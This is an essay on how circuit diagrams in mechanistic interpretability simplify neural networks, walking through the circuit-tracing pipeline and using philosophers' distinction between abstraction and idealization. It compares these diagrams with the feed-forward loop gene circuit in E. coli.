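# What abstraction and idealization remove from circuit descriptions of neural networks

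## How a network's computation becomes a circuit diagram

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from weights, which are numbers set by a training process, rather than from instructions written by hand. Large language models are neural networks, and anyone who has a model's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers with complete formal knowledge of a network's arithmetic still typically do not know how it performs a given task.

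Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the parts of a network that produce a given behavior. Much of its output consists of circuit descriptions. A circuit is a part of a network's computation, given as components and connections, that researchers credit with producing a particular behavior. Most readers see only a circuit diagram, which is a simplified drawing or summary of the circuit, usually labeled boxes connected by arrows. Researchers simplify the network several times to produce the diagram, and following those steps requires knowing what the network contains.

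### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for large language models. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The stack may have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025).

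Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers to use, unless one of them subtracts it.

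A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a set of weights $\alpha_{ij}$, one for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and uses them to form a weighted sum:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information that the head extracts from position $j$, and the weights together make up the attention pattern. For example, in the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired," a head at the word "it" might put most of its weight on "chicken" and "road". The formula separates the positions a head takes information from (the $\alpha$ part) and the information it copies (the $v$ part).

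The other component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative number in the result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers going into the second multiplication are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Because negative numbers are set to zero, the combined effect of two inputs is not always the sum of their separate effects, which makes MLPs hard to break down into parts.

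After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers who study a specific behavior often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability.

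Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The usual version, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) describe pretraining as adjusting the weights to minimize this loss over a large body of text.

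Most neurons are active for several unrelated things, which makes them poor building blocks for a circuit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to models having fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so that each concept cannot have its own neuron. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that they treat as representing one property of the input or output, such as "this is the word 'digital'" or "the next token is 'Austin'".

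### Mechanisms, schemas and sketches

Philosophers of science were describing systems in terms of parts and connections well before anyone drew circuits in language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of interpretability, applies a closely related definition to neural networks.

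A mechanism schema is a truncated, general description of a mechanism whose details someone can fill in. In the standard example, "DNA → RNA → Protein", a biologist can replace "DNA" with a specific sequence and explain the transcription that the first arrow stands for. A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill, often covered by words like "activate" or "inhibit". Schemas and sketches can look identical because both may consist of a few names joined by arrows, so a reader can tell them apart only by asking what anyone could put in place of the arrows.

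*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability research still lacks a shared formal definition of "mechanistic description".

### From "NDAG" to a drawing

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that produces circuit diagrams for individual prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a small 18-layer research model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continues with "DAG", which completes the acronym of a made-up organization. The model's vocabulary uses a separate marker for capital letters, so "DAG" is a single token, and the task is to explain why the model produces it. Five steps lead from the network to the published figure.

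The first step replaces the MLPs with readable features. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the MLPs do. At layer $\ell$ it computes

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's true output $y^{\ell}$. The matrices $W$ are what the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The sum is what makes it "cross-layer": a feature at layer 3 can contribute to the imitated output of layer 3 and of every layer after it.

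Training penalizes the gap between $\hat{y}$ and $y$. It also penalizes feature activity so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The researchers label a feature mainly by inspecting texts that strongly activate it. The result of this step is a replacement model, a copy of the original network in which features replace the MLPs and the attention heads are unchanged. Some teams use other units. *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that automates much of the process, keeps the model's own MLP neurons.

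Next the researchers freeze the attention patterns. They run the original model on one prompt, record its attention patterns, and treat these as constants in the replacement model, along with the scaling factors that keep the model's vectors in range. They also add error nodes, which carry whatever part of the activity the features fail to reproduce. The resulting "local" replacement model exactly matches the original's output on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the match holds only for that prompt because the error terms are specific to the input. Matching outputs do not guarantee matching internal steps, a distinction central to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation.

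Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another a matter of simple multiplication, and this is what allows the researchers to draw up an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

for a source feature with activation $a_s$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight between the two nodes. If a "Digital" feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to some later feature, the edge would contribute 1. Adding up all the edges that arrive at a feature gives its total input before the threshold. Nothing is missing from this bookkeeping, provided one accepts the frozen patterns. It is also unreadable: even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

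The third step is to prune the full attribution graph. An algorithm scores each node by its direct and indirect influence on the output and discards those with little influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way. The default settings keep roughly a tenth of the nodes, which can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

In the fourth step, a researcher groups similar features in the pruned graph into "supernodes". The acronym graph contains three features for the word "digital", which respond to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researcher merges them into one "Digital" supernode. Ameisen and colleagues do this grouping by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026)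 describes using a language model to do it for less than a dollar.

In the last step, the researchers draw the figure from the supernodes and their connections, choosing which groups and arrows to show. In the acronym figure, three main paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" in the prompt at the bottom to "DAG" at the top. Each word's features promote features for outputting its first letter in the correct position, with labels like "say D\_" and "say \_A". These promote a "say DAG" feature and the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output.

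The underlying graph also has features for being inside an acronym and for being inside one that starts with N. Both push toward the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word matters mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and so does not explain.

The researchers then tested the diagram on the original model, again with attention patterns held fixed. They flipped the sign of a supernode's activations and measured the effect on the others. Flipping either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA\_" supernode, as expected from the arrows. Flipping "say \_A" had only a minor effect on the output, and a clear effect appeared only when they made the intervention five times as strong. This is partly because "say \_A" contains a single feature while "say D\_" contains six, although the figure shows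 each as one box.

Other groups have used the same procedure. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that handles images as well as text. The team trains transcoders, builds a graph for a prompt, removes negligible edges, and has human experts derive the final circuit.

### What nobody measured

Ameisen and colleagues measure how often the replacement model gives the same answer as the original, and how much of the influence in a graph comes from features rather than from error nodes. They deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behavior their drawn subgraphs account for, because these drawings often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary.

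Lindsey and colleagues give the example of addition prompts. Many of the features active on these prompts seem to represent only that the prompt is about math, and many others make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't affect which number it outputs, and that is the part people want explained. By this reasoning, a diagram that can't reproduce the behavior by itself might still capture the interesting part.

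That seems a fair reason not to grade the drawings on this scale, but it leaves readers without a measure of how much of "DAG" the three paths would produce alone, or how much of the shortfall is really boring. Lindsey and colleagues openly call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues leave to future work the search for a more principled way to pick out the interesting parts and measure what gets lost.

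*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that, as the tools improve, the field's attention is moving from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. The acronym figure is a useful test case because each of the five steps behind it removed something or replaced it with something else. Which of these changes leave the description less detailed but still true, which make it false, and does what remains explain why the model wrote "DAG"?

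## Leaving detail out and describing it falsely

In *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, the philosopher of science Godfrey-Smith (2006) distinguishes between leaving things out while still giving a literally true description and treating something as having features that it clearly doesn't have. He calls a description abstract if it leaves a lot out, and idealized if it simplifies by departing from the truth.

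Abstraction is unavoidable because nobody can mention everything, and often nobody would want to. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, a paper about statistical mechanics, questions in what sense solving some $10^{23}$ coupled equations would explain a gas's behavior, because the regularities would be lost in the detail. Idealization is optional in principle, since a scientist could try never to write anything false, but Godfrey-Smith considers it close to essential in practice.

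Martin Jones (also published as Thomson-Jones) made almost the same distinction in 2005. He wrote that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", while abstraction "involves the omission of a truth" (quoted in Stuart and Kozlov 2024, *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*). Jones is strict about what counts as omission, describing abstraction as "a matter of complete silence" about the features left out (quoted in Sánchez-Dorado 2025, *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*). *Abstraction, idealization, operationalization* (2026) gives the example of the concept of a table, which doesn't include a color, although every real table has one. Using the concept leaves the color unspecified but doesn't deny that the table has one.

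In 2013, Arnon Levy and William Bechtel applied the distinction between abstraction and idealization to mechanisms, including small gene circuits such as the feed-forward loop. They consider a description abstract to the extent that it omits detail, and idealized where it misdescribes the mechanism.

Abstraction here means leaving out detail, which is different from the sense in which numbers, unlike chairs, are abstract. Elliott-Graves (2012), in *Abstract and Complete*, finds that people often confuse the two senses, and that abstraction understood as omission can be better defended against the objection that abstracting always misrepresents.

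A single description can be both abstract and idealized if different features are involved. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest kind of model of natural selection, which tracks how common the variants of one gene are in a population. The model abstracts by leaving out nearly everything about the organisms, and it idealizes by assuming that the population is infinitely large and that there is no mutation. Either idealization is enough to make the description as a whole not literally true. So one has to go through a circuit diagram claim by claim, because asking whether the whole diagram is abstract or idealized doesn't help much.

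### Three large parts and forty small ones

Suppose that a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by a logit difference of 4.0, and that this number is the sum of contributions from 43 components. Three of them contribute 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The other forty contribute 0.02 each, which makes 0.8 in all. (The numbers are invented, and real components interact in ways that make such neat sums rare.)

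The statement "These three components contribute 3.2" is true, but it leaves out the forty small components and the total. A reader who later learns about the missing 0.8 can add it to what they know without correcting anything.

The statement "The output is the sum of these three components" is false because it implies a logit difference of 3.2, when the actual difference is 4.0. Logit differences are logarithmic, so the model gives the right answer about 55 times the probability of the wrong one at 4.0, but would give it only about 25 times at 3.2. Someone who learns about the forty small components has to withdraw the statement.

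Levy later objected that the definitions by Jones and Godfrey-Smith tie abstractness too closely to truth, because they make every abstract description true by definition. On Levy's account, one description is more abstract than another if it contains less information about the same subject matter. Stuart and Kozlov give the example that "mammal" is more abstract than "Red-tailed Chipmunk". Abstractness in this sense doesn't depend on truth, so "a mammal ate the seeds" is more abstract than "a red-tailed chipmunk ate the seeds" even if a crow ate them.

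On this view, "these three contribute 3.2" is more abstract than a list of the three separate values, which is more abstract than a list of all 43. "The output is the sum of these three" also leaves out detail, but it is false. A researcher who answers criticism of a diagram by calling it an abstraction has therefore said only that it leaves out a lot of detail, and the critic may still be right that it is wrong.

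The definitions' other fault is that they don't clearly separate idealization from error. Levy counts a false simplification as an idealization only if the mismatch with the truth is deliberate. A researcher who has measured all 43 contributions is idealizing if they write "the output is the sum of these three" to keep a summary short. The same sentence is an error if the researcher stopped looking after finding three components and believes there are no more.

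The sentence is equally false in both cases, but only the first researcher knows that it's off by 0.8 and can warn people who need a better figure. Readers can't see what a paper's authors believed, but they can check whether the paper reports how much its description leaves unexplained, which is decent evidence.

Jones disagrees with Levy. For Jones, whether a model is an idealization depends on how the system really is, whatever the modelers think, so scientists can discover that a model was an idealization all along. Jones has a point, because whether a circuit description is false depends only on the network. But by Jones's usage, the second researcher's mistake would count as an idealization, which makes it sound more respectable than it was. It seems better to determine whether a description is false by looking at the network, and then to use Levy's distinction to say whether anyone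 knew it was false.

### Leaving a term out of an equation

Omitting something without describing it falsely can be hard, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it is hardest in mathematics. Suppose a physicist wants to ignore friction and writes an equation for a sliding block. The equation describes a block without friction, even if the physicist adds a comment that friction has only been omitted. To write an equation at all, one usually has to imagine that the unwanted factor is absent.

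The same thing happens with the 43 components. Writing

$$\text{logit difference} = 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6$$

comes to the same as writing forty more terms and setting each of them to zero. An equation for the whole output has no place for a term about which the writer would rather make no comment.

An exchange between two philosophers helps to show why. Steffen Ducheyne proposed that we abstract from a property when our model leaves it out, and that we idealize it when our model also puts a different property in its place. By these definitions, every idealization is also an abstraction. Nicholaos Jones replied in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?* (2008) that this confuses two meanings of "property", a parameter such as temperature and a value such as 304.5 kelvin. Abstracting means dropping the parameter, while idealizing means keeping it and giving it the wrong value. In the example, the parameter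 is the combined contribution of the small components, and its true value is 0.8. Someone who lists only the three large contributions has dropped this parameter, while someone who writes an equation for the whole output from the same three numbers has kept it and set it to zero.

There is a way out, which is to add a remainder:

$$\text{logit difference} = 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6 + r$$

Here $r$ stands for everything not listed. The equation is true whatever $r$ consists of, but $r$ explains nothing. The error nodes in an attribution graph are remainders of this sort. Biology also has equations that leave out a great deal without idealizing. Godfrey-Smith's example is the Price equation, which splits the change in an evolving population over one generation into parts. It uses the organisms' actual reproductive success and does not need to assume an infinite population.

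Without the remainder, the equation is still true of an imaginary network that has only three components. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is often natural to understand idealized descriptions this way, as descriptions of a simpler, imaginary version of the real system. Interpretability researchers are unusual in that they can build and run such a version. A replacement model is an example, and a statement can be true of it but false of the network it imitates.

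How much the falsehood matters depends on what the description is for. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* mentions a common analogy between idealizations and a mathematical series whose full sum describes the system truly. The 43 contributions form such a series, and the three-term equation truncates it. For predicting which of the two answers the model prefers, 3.2 is as good as 4.0 because both are above zero, but it's poor for predicting the probabilities. Godfrey-Smith separates how close an idealization is to the truth from how good it is, since a description that is far from true can serve its purpose well and one that is nearly true can be useless. Michael Weisberg sorts idealizations into three kinds according to what scientists want from them.

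### Can anyone leave things out without distorting the rest?

Some philosophers doubt that leaving detail out can be separated from describing it falsely. Sánchez-Dorado cites Collin Rice, who argues that leaving out some features would almost always distort others. For instance, if a biologist leaves out the environment, the account of how genes contribute to development is also wrong.

The example shows one way this happens. The largest component contributes 1.6 out of 4.0, or 40 percent. If a researcher drops the forty small components and recalculates the shares among the remaining three, the largest appears to contribute 50 percent. The omission led to this wrong figure, but the figure of 1.6 is still true. The error lies in the further claim that the component contributes half of the output, which would be true only if the three were the only components. Rice's warning is a good one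 because such errors are easy to make and hard to notice, but the researcher could have avoided this one by reporting only the 1.6.

Rice's own example is harder to answer, because genes and environment interact. When one part's effect depends on the state of another, the first part's contribution may be undefined if the description leaves out the second. Neural networks contain many such interactions, for example in their MLPs. A true statement about one of these parts would have to include the conditions under which it holds, such as the prompt used to measure the part's effect.

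Leif Hancox-Li, whom Sánchez-Dorado also cites, sees no general way to tell abstraction from idealization unless one decides in advance which omissions are harmless. Omitting a difference-maker, a factor whose change would change the behavior being explained, would then count as idealizing. This seems to confuse leaving out something important with saying something false. The statement "these three contribute 3.2" is true even though each of the forty small components it omits makes a difference of 0.02. It is unhelpful, perhaps badly so, to someone who needs to know about the other 0.8.

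Demetris Portides makes the more basic objection that abstraction and idealization can't be told apart by their relation to truth. On Portides's account, trying to distinguish them this way means looking only at finished descriptions and overlooking the thinking that produced them. Scientists pick out the features they want to study, rather than starting with a complete description and subtracting from it, and abstraction and idealization are both uses of this selective attention. A physicist who considers very few features of a pendulum arrives at the equation for one that swings forever, while considering more, including what slows it down, leads to the equation for one that comes to rest.

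This is a convincing account of how people build models, and it fits the acronym graph from the previous section. The researchers who pruned that graph were attending to strong influences, and the pruning itself didn't determine whether the result would be true. But someone looking at the finished figure has to decide what to believe about the network, and knowing what the researchers attended to doesn't help with that. The reader needs a distinction based on truth, even if it misses much about how scientists work. Portides's objection is still useful because it implies that pruning the graph doesn't settle whether the researchers abstracted or idealized. That depends on what they then claimed about the pruned version.

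In *Revisiting abstraction and idealization*, Zach (2022) examines a dispute about explanation in molecular biology and concludes that the concepts of abstraction and idealization are difficult to apply to scientific practice. Zach thinks they need more care only where an argument depends on them. The argument over whether a simplified circuit still explains anything clearly does depend on them.

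### What a blank in a diagram means

In writing, adding "only" to "these three contribute" rules out other contributors. A diagram of boxes and arrows has no equivalent of "only", so a blank space may mean either "no comment" or "nothing there".

The same omission can make a map incomplete or false, depending on how the map is read. Sánchez-Dorado describes how Marie Tharp, an oceanographer and geologist, drew the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s from ships' depth soundings and left out the water. As a record of depths, the map gives no information about the water. But Tharp also shaded the mountains as if the sun were casting their shadows, so as a picture the map shows a drained ocean. The ambiguity did no harm because readers know that the Atlantic has water in it.

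Gaps in the data were more awkward. Tharp drew slopes with fine lines and took care to show the plains as flat, so readers could easily have mistaken bare paper in an unexplored region for flat seabed. Tharp and two colleagues, Bruce Heezen and Maurice Ewing, filled most of the gaps with guesses based on nearby soundings. Tharp placed the map's large white legend over one area with almost no data. The heights are deliberately false too. The vertical scale is forty times the horizontal one because at true scale the ridge would have nearly vanished into a line along the bottom.

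Sánchez-Dorado thinks the case shows that omission and idealization are hard to separate in practice, and that abstraction also involves ordering the data into a pattern. Both points seem true of Tharp's work. But we can still ask what a reader of the map should believe about the stretched heights, the guessed slopes, and the area under the legend.

Causal graphs, which researchers in many fields use to show what affects what, come with a fixed rule for blanks. In the standard version, each variable $Y$ depends on the variables that have arrows into it, and on a noise term $U$ for influences that nobody has named:

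$$Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_k, U)$$

If a researcher includes a variable in the graph but draws no arrow from it to $Y$, they are claiming that it has no direct effect on $Y$. With $X_1$ to $X_k$ and $U$ held fixed, changing that variable would leave $Y$ exactly as it was. Omitting the variable altogether commits the researcher to less, because the noise term can account for its influence as long as the omitted variable doesn't affect two variables in the graph at once.

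A causal graph that shows all 43 components of the example but draws arrows to the output only from the three large ones is false, because removing any one of the other 40 would lower the logit difference by 0.02. A graph that shows only the three large components, with $U$ standing for the rest, can be true.

Roman Frigg, whom Stuart and Kozlov quote, has a stricter standard for abstraction, defining it as the "wholesale omission of a property". A model of a playground swing that contains no colors at all abstracts from color. A model that includes gravity but leaves out friction misrepresents the forces on the swing, because forces are something the model covers. By this standard almost any circuit diagram is idealized, since it shows some influences and omits others of the same kind. This standard is appropriate when someone calculates the output from the diagram, just as one calculates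 the swing's motion from the total force. It seems too strict for a figure presented as a selection, since the statement that gravity is the largest force on the swing can be true even though it leaves out friction.

Circuit diagrams look like causal graphs, so readers may well apply the causal rule and take a missing path to mean no effect. The acronym figure has no main path from the word "National", but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word works through the frozen attention patterns. The missing path therefore does not show whether the word made a difference.

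An abstraction can lead its users to a false belief over time, even if the description itself doesn't change. Godfrey-Smith describes how people deliberately leave some features out, notice how useful the result is, and conclude that the features don't exist.

Whether a simplifying step makes a description abstract or false depends on what the researchers claim about the parts they left out. If they make no claim, the description is abstract and may well be true. If they treat the parts as absent or inactive when they are in fact present and active, the description is false. It is an idealization if the researchers knew this and an error if they didn't. Researchers often don't make their claim explicit, and then the best evidence is how they use the diagram. Calling a drawn component important is compatible with any number of undrawn ones. But if researchers predict the output from the drawn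 components alone, or expect that removing the rest would change nothing, they are assuming that the undrawn components are absent or inactive.

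## A gene circuit that explains with most detail left out

Biologists have predicted how certain gene circuits behave using diagrams that show only a few components, and the circuits behaved as predicted in living cells. One of these circuits, the feed-forward loop, is Levy and Bechtel's main example in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013). They argue that the loop's pattern of connections explains its behavior, without details about the molecules that make up a particular loop.

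A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell reads to make a product, usually a protein. Some proteins attach to the DNA near a gene and make the cell read that gene faster or slower. Biologists draw an arrow from X to Y when protein X controls the gene for Y in this way.

In a feed-forward loop, X controls Y, and X and Y both control Z. X therefore acts on Z directly and, more slowly, through Y. In the version discussed here, X activates Y, and both activate Z through an AND gate, so the cell makes Z only while X and Y are both active. The biologist Uri Alon and colleagues found feed-forward loops in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* far more often than they would expect in a randomly connected network.

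### Waiting for Y

Suppose a signal switches X on. The cell starts making Y, but at first there is too little Y to satisfy the AND gate, so the cell makes no Z. It starts making Z once Y passes a threshold. If the signal ends before then, X switches off, the little Y the cell made disappears, and no Z is ever made. When a longer signal ends, the cell stops making Z immediately, because the gate also needs X.

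Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology* derives the length of the delay. Let the cell make Y at a constant rate $b$ and lose it at a rate proportional to the amount present:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = b - aY$$

Here $a$ is the removal rate. Y levels off when production equals loss, at the steady level $Y_{st} = b/a$. Starting from nothing, it gets there along the curve

$$Y(t) = Y_{st}\,(1 - e^{-at})$$

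Production of Z begins at the time $T$ when $Y(T)$ equals the threshold $K$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{a}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{1 - K/Y_{st}}\right]$$

The delay depends only on how fast the cell removes Y and how high the threshold is compared with the steady level Y eventually reaches. If Y has a half-life of 30 minutes and the threshold is half the steady level, the delay is 30 minutes. With a threshold at 90 percent of the steady level, it is about 100 minutes, because Y rises more slowly as it nears that level. At 10 percent, the delay is under 5 minutes, so the circuit hardly filters anything. If the threshold is above the steady level, the cell never makes Z.

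### The arabinose test

*E. coli* can live on the sugar arabinose but grows better on glucose. When glucose runs short, the cell produces a small molecule called cAMP, which activates a protein called CRP (X). CRP activates the gene for AraC (Y), which works as an activator only when arabinose is present. Together, CRP and AraC activate the genes (Z) for the enzymes that break arabinose down.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested the prediction in *The Coherent Feedforward Loop Serves as a Sign-sensitive Delay Element in Transcription Networks*. They used a fluorescent protein to follow the activity of the arabinose genes in growing cells. When they supplied cAMP with arabinose already present, the genes responded after a delay of about 20 minutes. When the cAMP signal ended, activity fell without delay.

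They compared this with the cell's system for digesting another sugar, lactose. Those genes also need both CRP and their own sugar, but CRP doesn't control the second regulator, so there is no loop. The lactose genes responded to cAMP without the delay. This makes it much less likely that the delay has an ordinary cause, such as the time cAMP needs to enter the cell, which would have slowed the lactose genes too. The team suggested that the loop keeps the cell from making arabinose enzymes every time glucose briefly runs low.

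### What the drawing omits and what it gets wrong

The three-letter drawing omits almost all of the chemistry, including the shape of AraC, the way AraC bends the DNA into a loop when there is no arabinose, and the RNA copy that the cell makes of a gene before building the protein. None of these details conflicts with the drawing, so omitting them is abstraction.

The AND gate and the threshold are different, because real genes don't switch on at a single concentration. A common description of how strongly a gene responds to Y, as a fraction of its maximum, is

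$$f(Y) = \frac{Y^2}{K^2 + Y^2}$$

In the graded model, the gene runs at half its maximum rate at the threshold, where $Y = K$. In the example with a 30-minute half-life and a threshold at half the steady level, the switch model has the cell making no Z at 15 minutes, while the graded model has the gene running at about a quarter of its maximum rate. Even when Y reaches its steady level, the graded model has the gene running at only 80 percent of its maximum.

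A brief signal does, then, have a small effect. In the graded model, a 15-minute signal produces about as much Z as a minute and a half of production at full speed, or roughly a tenth of what the cell would make if X controlled Z alone. Treating the response as a switch is strictly false, but the circuit still filters out most of a short signal. The simplification is therefore good enough to explain why short signals have little effect, though not to calculate how much enzyme a cell makes in those 15 minutes.

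Applying the formula to arabinose adds another falsehood. AraC represses its own gene, so the cell doesn't make it at the constant rate $b$. The drawing omits this self-repression, but the equation contradicts it. Alon openly presents the switch as an approximation, so it is an idealization rather than an error. Alan Love and Marco Nathan have found deliberate falsehoods of this kind in standard diagrams of gene expression.

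### A template, or already an explanation?

Machamer, Darden and Craver treat mechanism schemas as templates in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), and Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) places them between sketches and ideally complete descriptions. On this view, nobody would have explained the delay until they replaced X, Y and Z with CRP, AraC and the arabinose genes and described how they work.

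Critics took this to mean that more detail always makes a better explanation. *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohar, 2018) quotes two such criticisms. Batterman and Rice say mechanists believe that a model explains more as it gets more accurate and detailed. Levy complains that mechanists have no category for a model that is "deliberately 'sketchy'". Levy's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley built before anyone knew the structure of the molecules involved.

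Levy and Bechtel reject the template view because adding molecular detail to the loop, such as the full structure of AraC, wouldn't help explain why the response is late. The delay arises because there are two paths to Z, one of which works only after a protein has accumulated. Any molecules connected in this way, with suitable rates, would produce the same delay.

Levy and Bechtel (2016) extend the argument in *Towards Mechanism 2.0* with the example of genetic switches, which flip a gene between high and low activity. The molecules that turn the gene on or off are always attached to the DNA to some extent. Their structure stays the same when the switch flips, but their relative concentrations change, which changes how often each one attaches. A very detailed description of their structure could therefore miss the cause of the flip.

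This supports leaving structure out, but it also shows that connections alone are not enough. The arrows don't determine the behavior without the gate and quantities such as the concentrations and the terms in the delay formula. If either X or Y were enough to activate Z, the same three arrows would give a circuit that starts at once and is slow to stop. Kalir, Mangan and Alon reported something close to this in 2005 in the genes for the bacterium's flagella, the tails it swims with. In that circuit the effects of X and Y add together, and the loop keeps the genes active for a while after the signal has gone.

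Each arrow can stand for repression instead of activation, which gives eight versions of the loop, and some of them produce a short pulse of Z instead of a delay. Levy and Bechtel are right that the pattern explains the delay, provided that "pattern" includes the signs of the arrows, the gate and a rough idea of the rates. That is still a small part of what biologists know about AraC.

### Only the relevant details

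Craver and David Kaplan answered the critics in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) by denying that mechanists ever wanted every detail. Craver had already asked for a description of "all and only" the relevant components and features in his 2007 book. Baumgartner and Casini quote this wording in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025). The word "only" excludes many details, though what counts as relevant is still in dispute.

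According to Craver and Kaplan, an explanation shows why a phenomenon P occurs rather than some alternative P′, and which factors are relevant depends on that contrast. The complete mechanism for the contrast consists of all and only the factors relevant to getting P rather than P′. Other things being equal, a model that includes more of these factors explains the contrast better.

Which details of the arabinose circuit are relevant depends on the question. The arrow from CRP to AraC and the AND gate help explain why the response is late rather than immediate. The exact strength with which AraC binds to DNA hardly matters for that question, as long as the threshold stays in the right range. But if the question is why the delay lasts 20 minutes and not 40, binding strength becomes relevant because it helps to set the threshold.

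The contrast also gives a better reason for leaving out the "boring" features that Lindsey and colleagues found on addition prompts. A diagram without them can fully explain why the model writes one number rather than another, but not why it writes a number rather than a word.

In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw (2023) set out a procedure for finding which details are relevant to an explanation. Their example is a neuron whose electrical spike always peaks at 30 millivolts. A researcher describes the mechanism that produces this spike and the mechanisms that would produce higher ones. The researcher then picks the higher-peaking mechanism most similar to the real one and lists how the two differ. The explanation includes only the differences that all the higher-peaking mechanisms share.

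Applying this procedure to the loop gives an abstract answer. Some circuits respond at once because X alone controls Z, others because either regulator is enough, and others because the threshold is so low that Y crosses it almost immediately. The arabinose circuit differs from all of them, whatever their parts, because its Z responds only after X has slowly built up a supply of something else. So comparing mechanisms, as Craver and Kaplan recommend, leads to roughly the explanation that Levy and Bechtel wanted.

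Krickel and colleagues use this to argue that terms for patterns of connection are not placeholders. "Channel" was once a placeholder in neuroscience for whatever let ions through a cell membrane, until someone could describe it. They contrast that placeholder with a study of Alzheimer's disease by Yu and colleagues, who modeled 90 brain regions from recordings of the brain's magnetic activity. Patients did worse on cognitive tests when their normally best-connected regions had lost more connectivity. Listing every connection in every patient's brain wouldn't improve this explanation, because the lists would all differ, while the affected patients share the loss of connectivity.

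The argument is good, but the Alzheimer's example is weaker than the loop because its findings are correlations, as Krickel and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the lost connectedness causes the decline.

In *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini classify the kinds of abstraction that belong in a mechanistic explanation. Some abstractions treat a complex component as one unit, as when the drawing shows AraC as a single thing rather than a chain of amino acids. Others select some of a component's causal powers. AraC can repress its own gene as well as activate the arabinose genes, but the drawing shows only the activation. Still others pick out the organization, meaning which part acts on which.

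They hold that even an ideally complete explanation contains such abstractions, because the phenomenon it explains is general. A late response to cAMP happens in billions of cells that differ in many ways, and a description that fitted only one of them would explain that cell's response, not the general one.

### How much disagreement is left

Nobody in this debate now thinks that an explanation of why the response is late has to include the shape of AraC. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, require only that a model explaining how a system produces its behavior include something about the mechanism inside, rather than just redescribe the behavior. "The arabinose genes respond only to signals longer than 20 minutes" doesn't explain why they ignore shorter ones, just as a sleeping pill's power to cause sleep doesn't explain how it works. A description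 of the loop meets the requirement because it adds the two paths and the gate.

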